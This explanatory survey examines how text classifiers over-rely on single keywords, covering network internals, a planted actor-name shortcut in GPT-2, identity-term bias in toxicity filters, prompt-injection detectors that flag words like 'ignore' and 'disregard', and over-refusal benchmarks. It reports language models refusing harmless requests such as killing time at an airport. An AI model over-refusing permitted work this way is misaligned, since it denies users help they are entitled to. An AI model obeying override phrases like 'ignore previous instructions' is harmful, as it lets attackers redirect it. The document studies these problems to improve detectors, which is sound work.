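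The usual rule may also have produced an unusually poor model. Its accuracy on AG News peaked within the first few passes through the data and then declined, even on the training items, but Shende and colleagues continued for 100 passes. They also didn't search extensively for the best settings. Even so, the comparison suggests that inferring a classifier's keywords from its accuracy is risky, since the usual rule and cross-entropy differed by less than one percentage point in accuracy but their word lists were almost opposite.

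On IMDB film reviews, the word lists fit the results better. The usual rule gave the surname "greene" the maximum importance of 1.00 for positive reviews, while "worst" had −0.35 and "awful" −0.24. With cross-entropy, "greene" fell to 0.46, and "worst" and "awful" both strengthened to about −0.7. Accuracy on the test reviews rose from 85.5% to 88.6%. The usual rule reached 100% accuracy on the training reviews within a few passes, perhaps by using names that identify particular films, as the classifier in Wang and Culotta's study did with "spielberg".

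But a sensible list of words doesn't guarantee correct answers. In a collection of comments labelled with 28 emotions, the most important words for grief were "die", "mourn" and "RIP" under all the training rules. Only 0.18% of the comments were labelled as grief, and the machines trained with the new rules got an F1 of zero for that label, which means they correctly identified none of the grief comments in the test set.

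## How a keyword reaches the decision inside the network

A list of important words doesn't show how a network combines them. Researchers have studied this in convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers. These architectures differ in how a word like "league" affects the classification and in how other words can offset that effect.

### Phrase detectors in convolutional networks

A convolutional network processes a text through a window a few words wide, which slides along one word at a time. Each of the network's filters scores the words in the window. The network keeps only each filter's highest score in the whole text, a step called max-pooling, and sets negative scores to zero. For each category, a final layer multiplies each of these scores by a weight and adds up the results.

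Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, took such networks apart after training them on reviews of films, electronic products and local businesses. A filter's score for a phrase is a sum with one number per word, and the number depends on the word's place in the window. One filter scored two phrases as follows:

"is surprisingly good": 2.30 + 4.32 + 2.80 = 9.42
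"is not good": 2.30 − 3.40 + 2.80 = 1.70

"Good" adds 2.80 both times, but "not" cancels most of the total. A single-word model can't make this correction. The correction works only when both words fall within the window. In "not really all that good", a three-word window never contains both "not" and "good".

Max-pooling always returns some phrase, even if nothing in the text resembles what the filter detects. To separate real detections from irrelevant phrases, Jacovi and colleagues noted which category each filter supports and found the lowest score above which the network chose that category at least 75% of the time. When they set all scores below these thresholds to zero, about 44% of the pooled scores disappeared and accuracy on short film reviews rose slightly. One filter lost 99.99% of its scores, so the network had hardly been using it. An explanation that lists every phrase the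 network kept would therefore include many irrelevant ones.

Many filters detect more than one kind of phrase. In a filter that supported positive reviews of local businesses, 83% of the phrases above the threshold resembled "was super intriguing", and the other 17% began with "go wrong". These reviewers nearly always write "can't go wrong" or "won't go wrong", so the phrase usually signals a positive review. The filter gave "go wrong when" a score of about 7.7. Its three-word window starts at "go", so the score is the same whether the word before it is "can't" or "things". This could well be a naturally learned keyword shortcut, but Jacovi and colleagues didn't test sentences such as "things go wrong when it's busy", and another filter might correct the error.

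Max-pooling also affects repeated keywords. In naive Bayes, a second "league" counts as much as the first, while in a convolutional network it adds nothing to a filter that has already reached its maximum. But one strong occurrence can override a score that context has lowered. Suppose a filter gives "league" 4 points and subtracts 3 if "sold" comes next. "League sold shares" gets about 1 point. If the next sentence begins "The league said", that phrase gets 4, and the network keeps the 4 and discards the 1.

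Filters can also react to phrases that nobody would write. In one filter, the highest-scoring real phrase was "poorly designed junk", at 7.31, but "poorly displaying landfill" would score 10.28. On average, the best real phrase scored 30% below the best possible one. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that inserting a few such phrases into a text might cause a wrong answer, but they left this for later work.

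Although filters score whole phrases, much of a score can come from one word. "Perfect" contributes 3.62 of the 6.42 points for "still working perfect". *ShufText* (2021) found that shuffling the words of correctly classified texts hardly changed the predictions of a convolutional network or an LSTM, possibly for this reason.

### A running total in recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time, rather than in windows, and updates an internal state after each word. In a simple design, the final layer uses only the state after the last word. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues, 2020) measures how far and in which direction each word moves this state.

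The first experiment used an artificial language with one evidence word per category and one neutral word. The correct category was the one whose evidence word occurred most often, so counting was the right solution. With three categories, the network's states filled a triangle with one category at each corner. An evidence word moved the state towards its category's corner by about the same amount wherever it occurred, and the neutral word hardly moved it. The state had 128 numbers, but more than 97% of its variation lay in the plane of the triangle.

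Networks trained on three categories of AG News produced a less regular triangle. Most words had little effect, but "football" moved the state far towards Sports. With all four categories, the shape was a tetrahedron (a pyramid with four triangular faces) whose corners were World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech.

Four categories need only three dimensions because the network's probabilities depend on the differences between the scores. The probability of category c is

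p(c) = exp(s_c) / Σ exp(s_k),

where s_c is the score of category c and the sum runs over all categories k. Adding 1 to every score changes nothing, so the network doesn't need to store the overall level.

The table shows how such a network processes "The league sold shares to investors", using invented numbers. "League" adds 1 to Sports, "shares" and "investors" each add 1 to Business, and the other words add nothing.

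| Text so far | World | Sports | Business | Sci/Tech | Most probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | all four at 25% |
| The league | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Sports, 48% |
| The league sold shares | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Sports and Business, 37% each |
| The league sold shares to investors | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Business, 61% |

The state moves towards the Sports corner, then to a point halfway between Sports and Business, and finally towards Business. If "league" added 3 instead of 1, the network would work in the same way but end the sentence at 68% for Sports and 25% for Business, which is the wrong answer.

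The running total lasts until the end of the text only if the state doesn't drift back. Aitken and colleagues calculated how quickly small displacements of the state fade in different directions. If a displacement shrinks to half its size with each word, only 3% is left after five words. If it keeps 99% of its size with each word, about 70% is left after 35 words, the average length of an AG News description. In the four-category networks, three directions kept information for that long, and in nearly all the others it faded within a few words. The final layer therefore receives mostly the running total.

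A word that counts for one category can also count against another. Aitken and colleagues trained a bag-of-words model on AG News and compared how the 5,000 most common words changed its scores. The strongest correlations by far were −0.81 between a word's effects on Sports and Business, and −0.61 between its effects on Sports and Sci/Tech. The recurrent networks learned the same pattern. When a strong penalty on large weights flattened the tetrahedron into a square, Sports ended up diagonally opposite Business in 26 of 30 training runs and opposite Sci/Tech in the other four. This makes stories about league finances especially hard to classify, because "league" and "season" raise the Sports score and tend to lower the Business score.

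Recurrent networks can use word order as well as add up evidence from individual words. On reviews with star ratings, the most accurate networks did worse when Aitken and colleagues shuffled the words, so these networks were using some word order. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) describes a mechanism for this in networks that classify text as positive or negative. These networks store their running total as a position along a line. "Good" moves the network's state along the line, while "not" pushes it off to one side, where the following words have a different effect. In an artificial language in which "not" reversed the sentiment of the next four words, the state stayed off the line for four steps.

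A similar mechanism could reduce the effect of "league" near "sold shares". But Aitken and colleagues found that in the news networks, a word had a fairly uniform effect, whatever total the network had already reached. They described general patterns, so there could be exceptions for particular combinations of words.

### Word vectors and attention in transformers

In a transformer, part of a keyword's effect can already be in its vector when the word enters the network. Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, studied how this comes about in a model with a single attention layer and two labels. They define a word's signed frequency as

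α = (occurrences under the positive label − occurrences under the negative label) / (number of words in the dataset).

After one training step, each word's vector has moved by roughly (η/2) × α × v, where η is the step size, α depends on the word's counts in the training data, and v is the direction that the output layer scores as positive.

This favours common words. A word with 300 positive and 200 negative occurrences gets a push proportional to 100, while one with 30 positive and one negative gets only 29. PMI would rank them the other way round. Early in training, the model would respond more to the common word, even though the rare one is an almost perfect keyword. Later training steps can change this.

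Wu and colleagues also proved that attention then learns to pick out the words that predict the label. The proof assumes that each text contains exactly one such word and requires vectors with more than 10⁴⁴ numbers, even for a dataset of two texts with two words each. Their experiments are more convincing. In a two-layer model trained on film and business reviews, the vectors of words more common under one label pointed towards that label, and those words received more attention.

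Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, looked for the layers where sentiment words take effect in a larger transformer. He used activation patching, which runs the network on two similar sentences, copies one layer's activations from one run into the other, and measures how much the answer changes. GPT-2 was not fine-tuned, so he trained a simple classifier on its last layer to produce the answer. Swapping a positive word for a negative one had its largest effect in the first four of the twelve layers, at the word's position, and the effect there hardly depended on the rest of the sentence.

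Hatua also concludes that negation and sarcasm enter mainly in the last four layers, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the same experiment, simple word swaps such as "incredible" for "abysmal" also had their largest effect in the last layer, although they don't change the context. The sentiment classifier takes its input directly from that layer, so patching it probably has a large effect however the sentences differ.

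### Actors' names in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, traced a shortcut from the input to the answer. They planted actors' names in film reviews so that the names predicted whether a review was positive or negative, and trained GPT-2 to give the label at the end of the review. Actors' names are a realistic choice because reviews normally contain names, and a classifier can learn by itself to link a name like "spielberg" with praise. The planted link appeared in only 72 reviews, about 0.3% of the total (the paper misprints this as 0.03%).

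Patching showed that the early layers process the name, and particular attention heads in later layers then carry its effect to the position where GPT-2 predicts the label. These heads, which Eshuijs and colleagues call Label Heads, turn information from the name into support for one label.

The result has been described as a premature decision, made before the model has processed the complete review. In GPT-2, each position can use only the text up to that point, so if an actor's name occurs in the second sentence, its representation can't contain anything about the sentences that follow. If a review begins "With this actor in the lead I expected a treat" and then complains for three paragraphs, any signal for "positive" that the network forms at the name is the same as it would be if the rest of the review were full of praise.

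A head that supports "positive" may not decide the label by itself. GPT-2's final scores add up contributions from all its heads and layers, so others that respond to the complaints can outweigh that head if their combined contribution is larger. The name's effect resembles that of "football" in a recurrent network, except that the information stays at the name's position until a later head reads it.

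### Head-based Token Attribution

Eshuijs and colleagues used these findings to develop a method for detecting shortcuts, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). HTA combines a head's attention to each word with what the head passes on, because a head may attend strongly to a word without passing on anything from it that affects the label. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts that earlier researchers could change attention patterns drastically without changing the predictions.

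The method begins with a single run of the classifier, which records the output of each head at the position where the model predicts the label. For each head, it calculates how much this output favours one label over the other:

D = a · (u₊ − u₋),

where a is the head's output, and u₊ and u₋ are the directions that the final layer reads as "positive" and "negative". Heads with a large D, in either direction, are the relevant ones.

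HTA then traces D back to the words. A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to,

a = Σ Aᵢ (xᵢ W),

where Aᵢ is the attention paid to token i, xᵢ is that token's representation when it reaches the head, and W is a matrix that determines what the head passes on. D is therefore also a sum, and the share of token i is

Dᵢ = Aᵢ × (xᵢ W) · (u₊ − u₋).

Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to an actor's name and 10% to "boring". Before weighting by attention, the name contributes 5 towards "positive" and "boring" contributes −4. The name then scores 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 and "boring" scores 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4. If the other words contribute nothing, D is 2.6. Unlike the length of the gradient, the sign of each score shows which label the word supports.

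*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* compares HTA with integrated gradients and LIME on the planted names and concludes that HTA detects shortcuts effectively. HTA also needs much less computation than LIME, which runs the classifier 3,000 times for each text according to the paper's main text, or 1,000 times according to its appendix. However, the comparison favors HTA, because Eshuijs and colleagues designed it after seeing how planted names travel through the network and then tested it on planted names. A shortcut based on writing style would be harder to find, because its effect would be spread over many tokens. HTA also covers only the heads, so it misses anything that the network's other components add at the final position.

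A high score for a token doesn't always mean that the word itself matters, since its representation also contains information from other words. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) measured this by training logistic regression to recognise a document's topic from the representations of function words alone, such as "the", "it" and "of". In the first layers, these words were much less informative than nouns and verbs, but in the later layers they were almost as informative. The models tested read text in both directions. GPT-2 reads only from left to right, but a "the" that follows "league" could still take up some of the meaning of "league", and HTA would then give the credit to "the".

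### Switching off the heads

The heads pass on the name's effect, so switching them off tests their importance. On reviews where the name pointed to the wrong label, the shortcut had lowered GPT-2's accuracy by about 30 points. Switching off the shortcut heads reduced this loss to about 6 points and hardly changed accuracy on ordinary reviews. This shows that the heads caused most of the errors and that GPT-2 could classify the reviews correctly without them. There was no such evidence for the 64 neurons of Das and colleagues.

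Switching off heads does little harm here partly because the shortcut is a planted name, which the model loses nothing by ignoring. A head that passes on "league" probably also passes on "season" and "striker", so switching it off could make the model worse at classifying ordinary match reports.

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) has a measure for this problem, although its experiments use sequences of numbers instead of text. For each head, one records how many points of accuracy are lost without it on examples where the shortcut gives the right answer (s₁) and on examples where it gives the wrong one (s₂). The head's selectivity is

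|s₁ − s₂| / (|s₁| + |s₂|).

If switching off a head lowers the score on the first group by 10 points and raises it on the second by 20, s₁ is 10, s₂ is −20, and the selectivity is 30 / 30 = 1. If it lowers the score by 10 points on both, the selectivity is 0 and the head is generally useful. A head that helps only on the second group also has a selectivity of 1, so the signs of s₁ and s₂ are needed to tell which group a head helps. For "league", the two groups would be Sports items and Business items that contain the word.

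### Insults and emotions without planted words

Newer studies have begun to look at natural keywords, mostly outside news. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) used transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that approximate what a network's layers compute. For toxicity, features in the first layer were enough to predict the output of a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, and later layers changed little. The paper calls this a "lexically grounded circuit", which is what one would expect if the classification depends mostly on insults.

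For sentiment, the most informative feature was active in 87 of 100 cases, but about equally for positive and negative texts. It seems to have detected the kind of text rather than its sentiment. So a feature can help predict a classifier's confidence without representing either category.

*Whether, Not Which* (2026) used short clinical descriptions of emotional situations that contain hardly any emotion words. Simple classifiers trained on the activations of language models still recognised emotion in them, with an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.99. The paper concludes that word-level clues can't explain this, but it checked the texts only against lists of emotion words. A description that mentions a funeral could pass this check, even though "funeral" indicates the emotion almost as clearly as "sad". A bag-of-words model trained on some of the descriptions and tested on others would have been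 a stricter comparison. Finding information about emotion in the activations also doesn't show that the models would use it to choose a label.

### When adding up words is a shortcut

Adding up words often works well for classifying news by topic, since many keywords are legitimate evidence. Word order adds little even for sentiment. In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021), a program received only the unordered words of each SST-2 sentence, arranged them into a likely order and passed the result to BERT. BERT kept at least 94% of its accuracy on these reconstructed sentences.

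Even if BERT ignores word order, it could still consider the words together instead of adding up a separate contribution from each. For example, it could give "league" less weight when "shares" and "investors" also occur, which would handle the sale of shares correctly. A network that only adds can't adjust the contribution of "league" in this way.

Adding up points from words becomes a keyword shortcut when one word counts for too much. In the table's example, "league" was harmless at 1 point but decisive at 3, when outweighing it would have taken four Business words. The right number of points depends on how such stories are actually distributed, so one can't find it by looking inside the network.

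A test would therefore need a few hundred news items that contain "league" along with two or three typical Business words, with labels that people have checked. Suppose 20% of these items belong in Sports. If the classifier gives Sports an average probability of about 20%, it is giving the word appropriate weight, even if it gets some items wrong. If the average is 68%, it is relying on a keyword shortcut.

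The same items could also test whether the network does more than add up words. One could measure the push from "league" in the business stories, using HTA for a transformer or the movement of the state for a recurrent network, and compare it with the push in match reports. A much smaller push in the business stories would mean that the network adjusts the word's effect to its context. If the push is the same but the probabilities are right, the network is adding up words accurately.

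## Moderation and safety filters that react to single words

Websites and AI companies use text classifiers to decide what people may post or ask. A classifier that gives too much weight to a single word can hide a harmless comment or block a harmless question. Most tests of these filters therefore report the false alarm rate, the percentage of harmless texts that a filter flags.

### Identity terms in toxicity filters

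Many websites use classifiers to find toxic comments. People who post insults often name the group they are insulting, so words like "gay" or "Muslim" can be more common in toxic comments than in others. A classifier may then learn to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

Suppose that 10% of comments are toxic and that the name of a group occurs in 2% of toxic comments and 0.4% of harmless ones. When a naive Bayes filter finds the name, it multiplies the odds of toxicity by 5, which raises the probability from 10% to 36%. If the comment also contains a word that is twice as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones, the probability rises to 53% and the filter may hide the comment. Without the group's name, the probability would be 18%.

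*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon et al., 2018) studied this problem using template sentences in which only the identity term changed. Neither "My neighbour is Muslim" nor "My neighbour is tall" is toxic, so if a filter gives the first a much higher toxicity score, it must be reacting to the word "Muslim". Changing that word is a counterfactual edit that leaves the correct label unchanged. Template sentences are short, though, and a filter may behave differently on longer comments, which provide more context.

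Researchers can test classifiers on real comments with the CivilComments dataset. Ravuru and Srivastava used a version with about 269,000 training comments and 16 groups, each combining an identity with a label, such as harmless comments that mention Muslims. Their retrained classifiers roughly matched the 70.1% worst-group accuracy of an earlier method that needed hand-labelled groups. The retrained classifiers still misclassified more than a quarter of the comments in the worst group.

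That figure isn't a false-alarm rate, because the worst group may consist of toxic comments that the classifier missed. The groups also depend on what a comment mentions, and comments about religion may be hard to classify for reasons other than the religion's name. Template sentences are better for testing the effect of a word, while CivilComments is better for measuring how often a classifier goes wrong on real text.

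### Harmless sentences with words typical of attacks

Prompt injection is text meant to redirect a language model, such as an instruction hidden in a web page that the model is summarising. Some developers put a detector in front of the model to classify each input as harmless or an attack, and block the attacks. A well-known attack is to tell the model to ignore its previous instructions, so "ignore" could easily become a keyword for the detector.

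Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test called NotInject to find out whether this happens. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of harmless texts and in a collection of attacks, and calculated

Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w),

where R_b is the rank of word w in the harmless texts and R_m its rank in the attacks. A word in 3,000th place in harmless texts and 200th place in attacks gets a score of 2,800. A word that is rare in both can score even higher, for example by moving from 20,000th to 15,000th place. The list therefore needed checking, and a language model and three people with security expertise removed words with no particular connection to attacks.

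This left 113 words. The language model GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless texts. A third contained one of the words, a third contained two, and a third contained three. Li and Liu reviewed the texts by hand. The table compares false alarms on these texts with those on harmless texts from two other test collections. The first five systems are purpose-built detectors, and the next three are language models.

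| System | Other harmless texts | NotInject |
|---|---|---|
| Fmops | 65.4% | 94.4% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 94.7% |
| PromptGuard | 73.2% | 99.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 43.4% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Llama 2 | 39.0% | 23.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| InjecGuard (Li and Liu's own detector) | 14.3% | 12.7% |

ProtectAI v2 gives clearer evidence of a keyword shortcut than the models with the most dramatic figures. Its false-alarm rate was three times as high on NotInject as on the other harmless texts. Fmops, Deepset and PromptGuard flagged about two-thirds or more of those other texts too, so much of their false-alarm rate has nothing to do with the 113 words. Even for ProtectAI v2, the two sets of texts differ in more than those words. A stricter test would pair each NotInject sentence with a copy in which an ordinary word replaces the suspicious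 one.

NotInject contains only harmless texts, so a detector that never flagged anything would score 100%. Li and Liu nonetheless describe the 56.6% accuracy of ProtectAI v2 on it as close to random guessing. Llama Guard 3 scored close to 100% on NotInject but missed most of the attacks in a separate test.

False-alarm rates on NotInject vary widely among later systems. In *CourtGuard* (2025), detectors built on the language models Llama and Phi all had rates below 10%, and those using Phi flagged only about 1% of the texts. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a system whose false alarms rose from 3 to 13 of the 339 texts when its developers added a single component.

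If suspicious words cause the errors, more of them should cause more errors. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports this pattern for three general safety filters. Granite flagged 1.8% of the texts with one suspicious word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard rose from 0% to 3.5%, and WildGuard from 0.9% to 2.7%. Each percentage is based on 113 texts, so WildGuard's increase represents only two more flagged texts. A fourth filter, LLaDA-Guard, made no errors.

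But the subject of a text could also be responsible. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) found that a detector often confused text about instructions or security with an actual attack. A sentence with three suspicious words is also more likely to be about security.

### Retraining on the suspicious words

Li and Liu also proposed a way to reduce false alarms. After training a detector normally, they gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so they assumed the detector had learned to overweight any token it flagged. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing these tokens, and retrained the detector from scratch with the new texts added.

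The detector's false-alarm rate on NotInject was 24.8% after training on the basic collection. It rose to 35.7% when Li and Liu added 435 examples, including attacks, in underrepresented formats such as emails and tables. Retraining with the 1,000 harmless texts reduced it to 12.7% without making the detector worse at finding attacks. An existing method for suppressing shortcuts reduced false alarms almost as much, but it made the detector miss more attacks.

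The test favours this method, though. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the new training texts and the NotInject texts by working one, two or three given words into a harmless passage, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise such passages. Li and Liu's main comparison also lacks a version with 1,000 harmless texts built from random words, which would show whether the choice of words mattered.

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested whether such retraining helps with prompts from other sources. They assembled 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as computer security and developers' instructions to language models. They selected 872 by topic from three public collections of conversations and instructions, and the other 600 were written for the test.

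They trained three detectors: logistic regression on single words and word pairs, and two neural networks related to BERT, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. They then retrained the two networks with 419 extra harmless prompts written the same way as the 600. The table gives the false-alarm rates, averaged over five training runs.

| Detector | Ordinary harmless prompts | Collected prompts | Collected, after retraining | Written prompts | Written, after retraining |
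|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 5.1% | 46.2% | not tested | 33.2% | not tested |
| DistilBERT | 2.5% | 46.1% | 39.0% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| DeBERTa | 1.2% | 31.4% | 31.0% | 48.1% | 0.1% |

Retraining almost eliminated false alarms on the written prompts but hardly helped DeBERTa with the collected ones. DistilBERT improved by seven points on the collected prompts, but results varied so much between training runs that the gain could be due to chance. Using 419 extra prompts instead of 100 made no consistent difference. Shire and Kim didn't try retraining on collected prompts, which might work better. Their result is a good reason to doubt that InjecGuard's improvement on NotInject would fully carry over to the questions people actually ask.

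### Which words raise the alarm

The logistic regression detector gave its highest weights to common words like "and" and "the", followed by a group of words connected with attacks, including "disregard", "instructions", "system" and "hidden". Many harmless prompts also contain such words. Among the collected prompts, 22.7% contained terms for overriding instructions and 39.2% referred to systems, tools or context. The detector assigned an 85% probability of attack to a user's request for help making a legal research tool more resistant to manipulation.

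This shows how keywords can cause false alarms in a linear model, but not how many false alarms they caused. Shire and Kim didn't report what happened when they removed the words, and they have no comparable evidence for the two networks. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of the collected prompts that contained phrases such as "act as a" and 24.7% of the others, so it may rely on common phrases as well as single words. Flagging rates also varied by prompt source in a way that these phrases couldn't explain.

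Shire and Kim tried the whole range of thresholds for flagging a text, but none of the three detectors could reduce false alarms on the collected prompts to 10% while keeping an F1 of at least 0.95 on the ordinary test set. A slightly higher threshold wouldn't help DeBERTa, which in one training run gave 32% of the harmless security prompts an attack probability of at least 90%. DeBERTa's expected calibration error was only about 0.01, as low as for the AG News classifiers of Bihani and Rayz.

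Shire and Kim chose the security prompts because they are difficult, so the false-alarm rates for them don't predict how often a detector would go wrong in everyday use. But when attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, they calculate that only 7% of DeBERTa's alarms would be correct, which means it would block about 13 harmless prompts for every attack it caught.

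### "Kill" in a harmless question

A language model can also refuse a request itself. Unlike a classifier, it has no fixed list of categories, and a refusal is only one of the many texts it can write. Researchers can still compare it fairly with a classifier if they sort its answers into refusals and other answers, test it on requests for which the right decision is clear, and know whether a filter blocked the request before the model could answer.

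The best-known test is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). It has 250 safe questions, 25 for each of ten types. One type uses words that also have a harmless meaning, as in killing a Python process, which means stopping a program. Others use figures of speech like "kill time", or ask about violence in a video game. The test also includes 200 unsafe questions, which differ from the safe ones as little as possible, to catch models that answer everything.

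With its developer's original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without that prompt, full refusals fell to 14%. The model's weights were the same both times, so its reaction to a word like "kill" can't be determined by the weights alone. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe questions, but 13 of those 16 refusals were about the private details of fictional characters, and it refused none of the questions with double meanings. The total score therefore measures more than keyword errors.

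When someone asked how to kill time at an airport, Llama 2 gave a partial refusal. It first declined to suggest anything harmful or illegal, then listed safe ways to pass the time. The model evidently had enough information to interpret the phrase correctly, yet it still reacted to the literal meaning. An ordinary classifier outputs only a label, which would not show this conflict.

Röttger and colleagues attribute this to lexical overfitting, or excessive sensitivity to particular words or phrases. They suspect that "killing" appeared mostly in unsafe requests in the data used to train Llama 2 to refuse, much as identity terms can appear mostly in toxic comments.

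Newer models refuse far fewer of these questions. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), six models each refused between one and seven of the 250 questions (0.4% to 2.8%). On FalseReject, a newer and harder set of harmless requests, the rates were between 15.2% and 45.2%. Developers have had three years to train against questions like those in XSTest, so low rates there don't show that the problem has disappeared.

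The same paper shows why it matters whether a model or a filter rejected a request. On OR-Bench-Hard, another set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, Opus 5 refused 6.2% of the prompts and a separate filter blocked 17.4%, so nearly three-quarters of the apparent refusals came from a classifier. Shire and Kim point out that a user can sometimes rephrase a request after a model refuses it, whereas text that a filter blocks never reaches the model.

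In *RefusalBench* (2026), three models refused more than half of a set of legitimate biology research requests. The models may have reacted to particular terms or to the whole subject, so a high refusal rate doesn't prove that single words caused the refusals.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, tested single words more directly in eight open models. They took harmless prompts that a model tended to refuse and replaced one influential word with a synonym that had no association with harm. This lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model, while replacing a word that seemed unimportant changed it by at most two points. Because the requests kept their meaning, the drop is good evidence that the models gave some words too much weight.

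They also added an unrelated alarming word to the end of harmless prompts, which raised one model's refusal rate by 37 percentage points compared with adding a neutral word. This result is harder to interpret because the model treated the added word as part of the request in almost all its refusals, and a person might also wonder why the word was there.

### What tests from outside can't reach

Tests of working systems have an advantage over experiments with planted shortcuts. If a detector overreacts to "ignore" or "kill", it learned to do so from the data its developers chose, not from examples inserted for an experiment. These tests also include the filters and instructions that surround a model in use, and they show how a mistake affects the user.

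Outsiders usually can't see the training data. Li and Liu note that the developers of the detectors they tested had not released the training data, and for the same reason Röttger and colleagues couldn't check their suspicion about "killing". Without the data, nobody can compare a word's effect on the filter with how often the word appears in attacks and in harmless texts.

Outsiders usually can't examine the network inside a commercial system, so they can't switch off a neuron or an attention head. They can still edit a text and resubmit it, but the system may change between tests. For example, Röttger and colleagues got slightly different answers from GPT-4 to the same prompts at different times, even though they had chosen settings meant to prevent random variation.

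### "Thorough" and "seem" in peer reviews

Detectors of AI-written text raise similar concerns, because a false alarm can lead to an accusation against a student or a peer reviewer. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) trained their own detectors, which gave them access to the data and the internals. They fine-tuned a language model to recognise AI-written text and used SAEs to split its activations into features. They then had another language model describe each feature in words, kept the features whose descriptions predicted their activity well, and trained a logistic regression classifier on those features.

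The resulting classifiers were nearly perfect on reviews of scientific papers, so the researchers suspected that something in the data made the task too easy. Several of the most influential features responded to single words. The table shows how many human and AI reviews activated four of these features, and how much each feature changed the log-odds that a review was AI-written. The first two rows come from separate detectors, one for reviews by Llama 3.1 and the other for reviews by GPT-4o.

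| Feature's description | Human reviews | AI reviews | Change in log-odds of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thorough" | 9,606 | 79,708 | +0.99 |
| "Potential" | 15,012 | 92,929 | +0.52 |
| "Seem" or "seems", giving an opinion | 59,993 | 1,133 | −0.81 |
| "See", referring the reader elsewhere | 42,744 | 755 | −0.84 |

A change of 0.99 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the word "thorough" made a review look considerably more like AI writing, although thousands of human reviewers had used it. The words "seem" and "see" together would more than offset this effect.

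Dugan and colleagues tested the features' effects by having a language model rewrite reviews to remove one feature at a time. For the detectors built from the fine-tuned model, the expected and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.80, and 99% of the features changed the result in the expected direction. The classifier therefore depends on much of what is in the features' descriptions, though a rewrite can change other things too.

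Dugan and colleagues leave open whether these words are spurious. They argue that a habit found consistently in AI writing could be legitimate evidence, even if it is only a formatting quirk. By that standard, "thorough" could be as legitimate a sign of AI writing as "league" is of Sports, as long as AI systems keep overusing it and people don't start to. Other features look less defensible. On a broader collection of texts, one version of the classifier relied heavily on signs of where a text came from, such as web page code and software licences.

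The descriptions can also be too broad. In an informal check, Dugan and colleagues found that about half of the features they examined matched their descriptions almost perfectly, while many of the others were active in fewer places than their descriptions implied. They give the example of a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears in the data only after "Hello", the description will just be "Tom", and checking it will not reveal the mistake.
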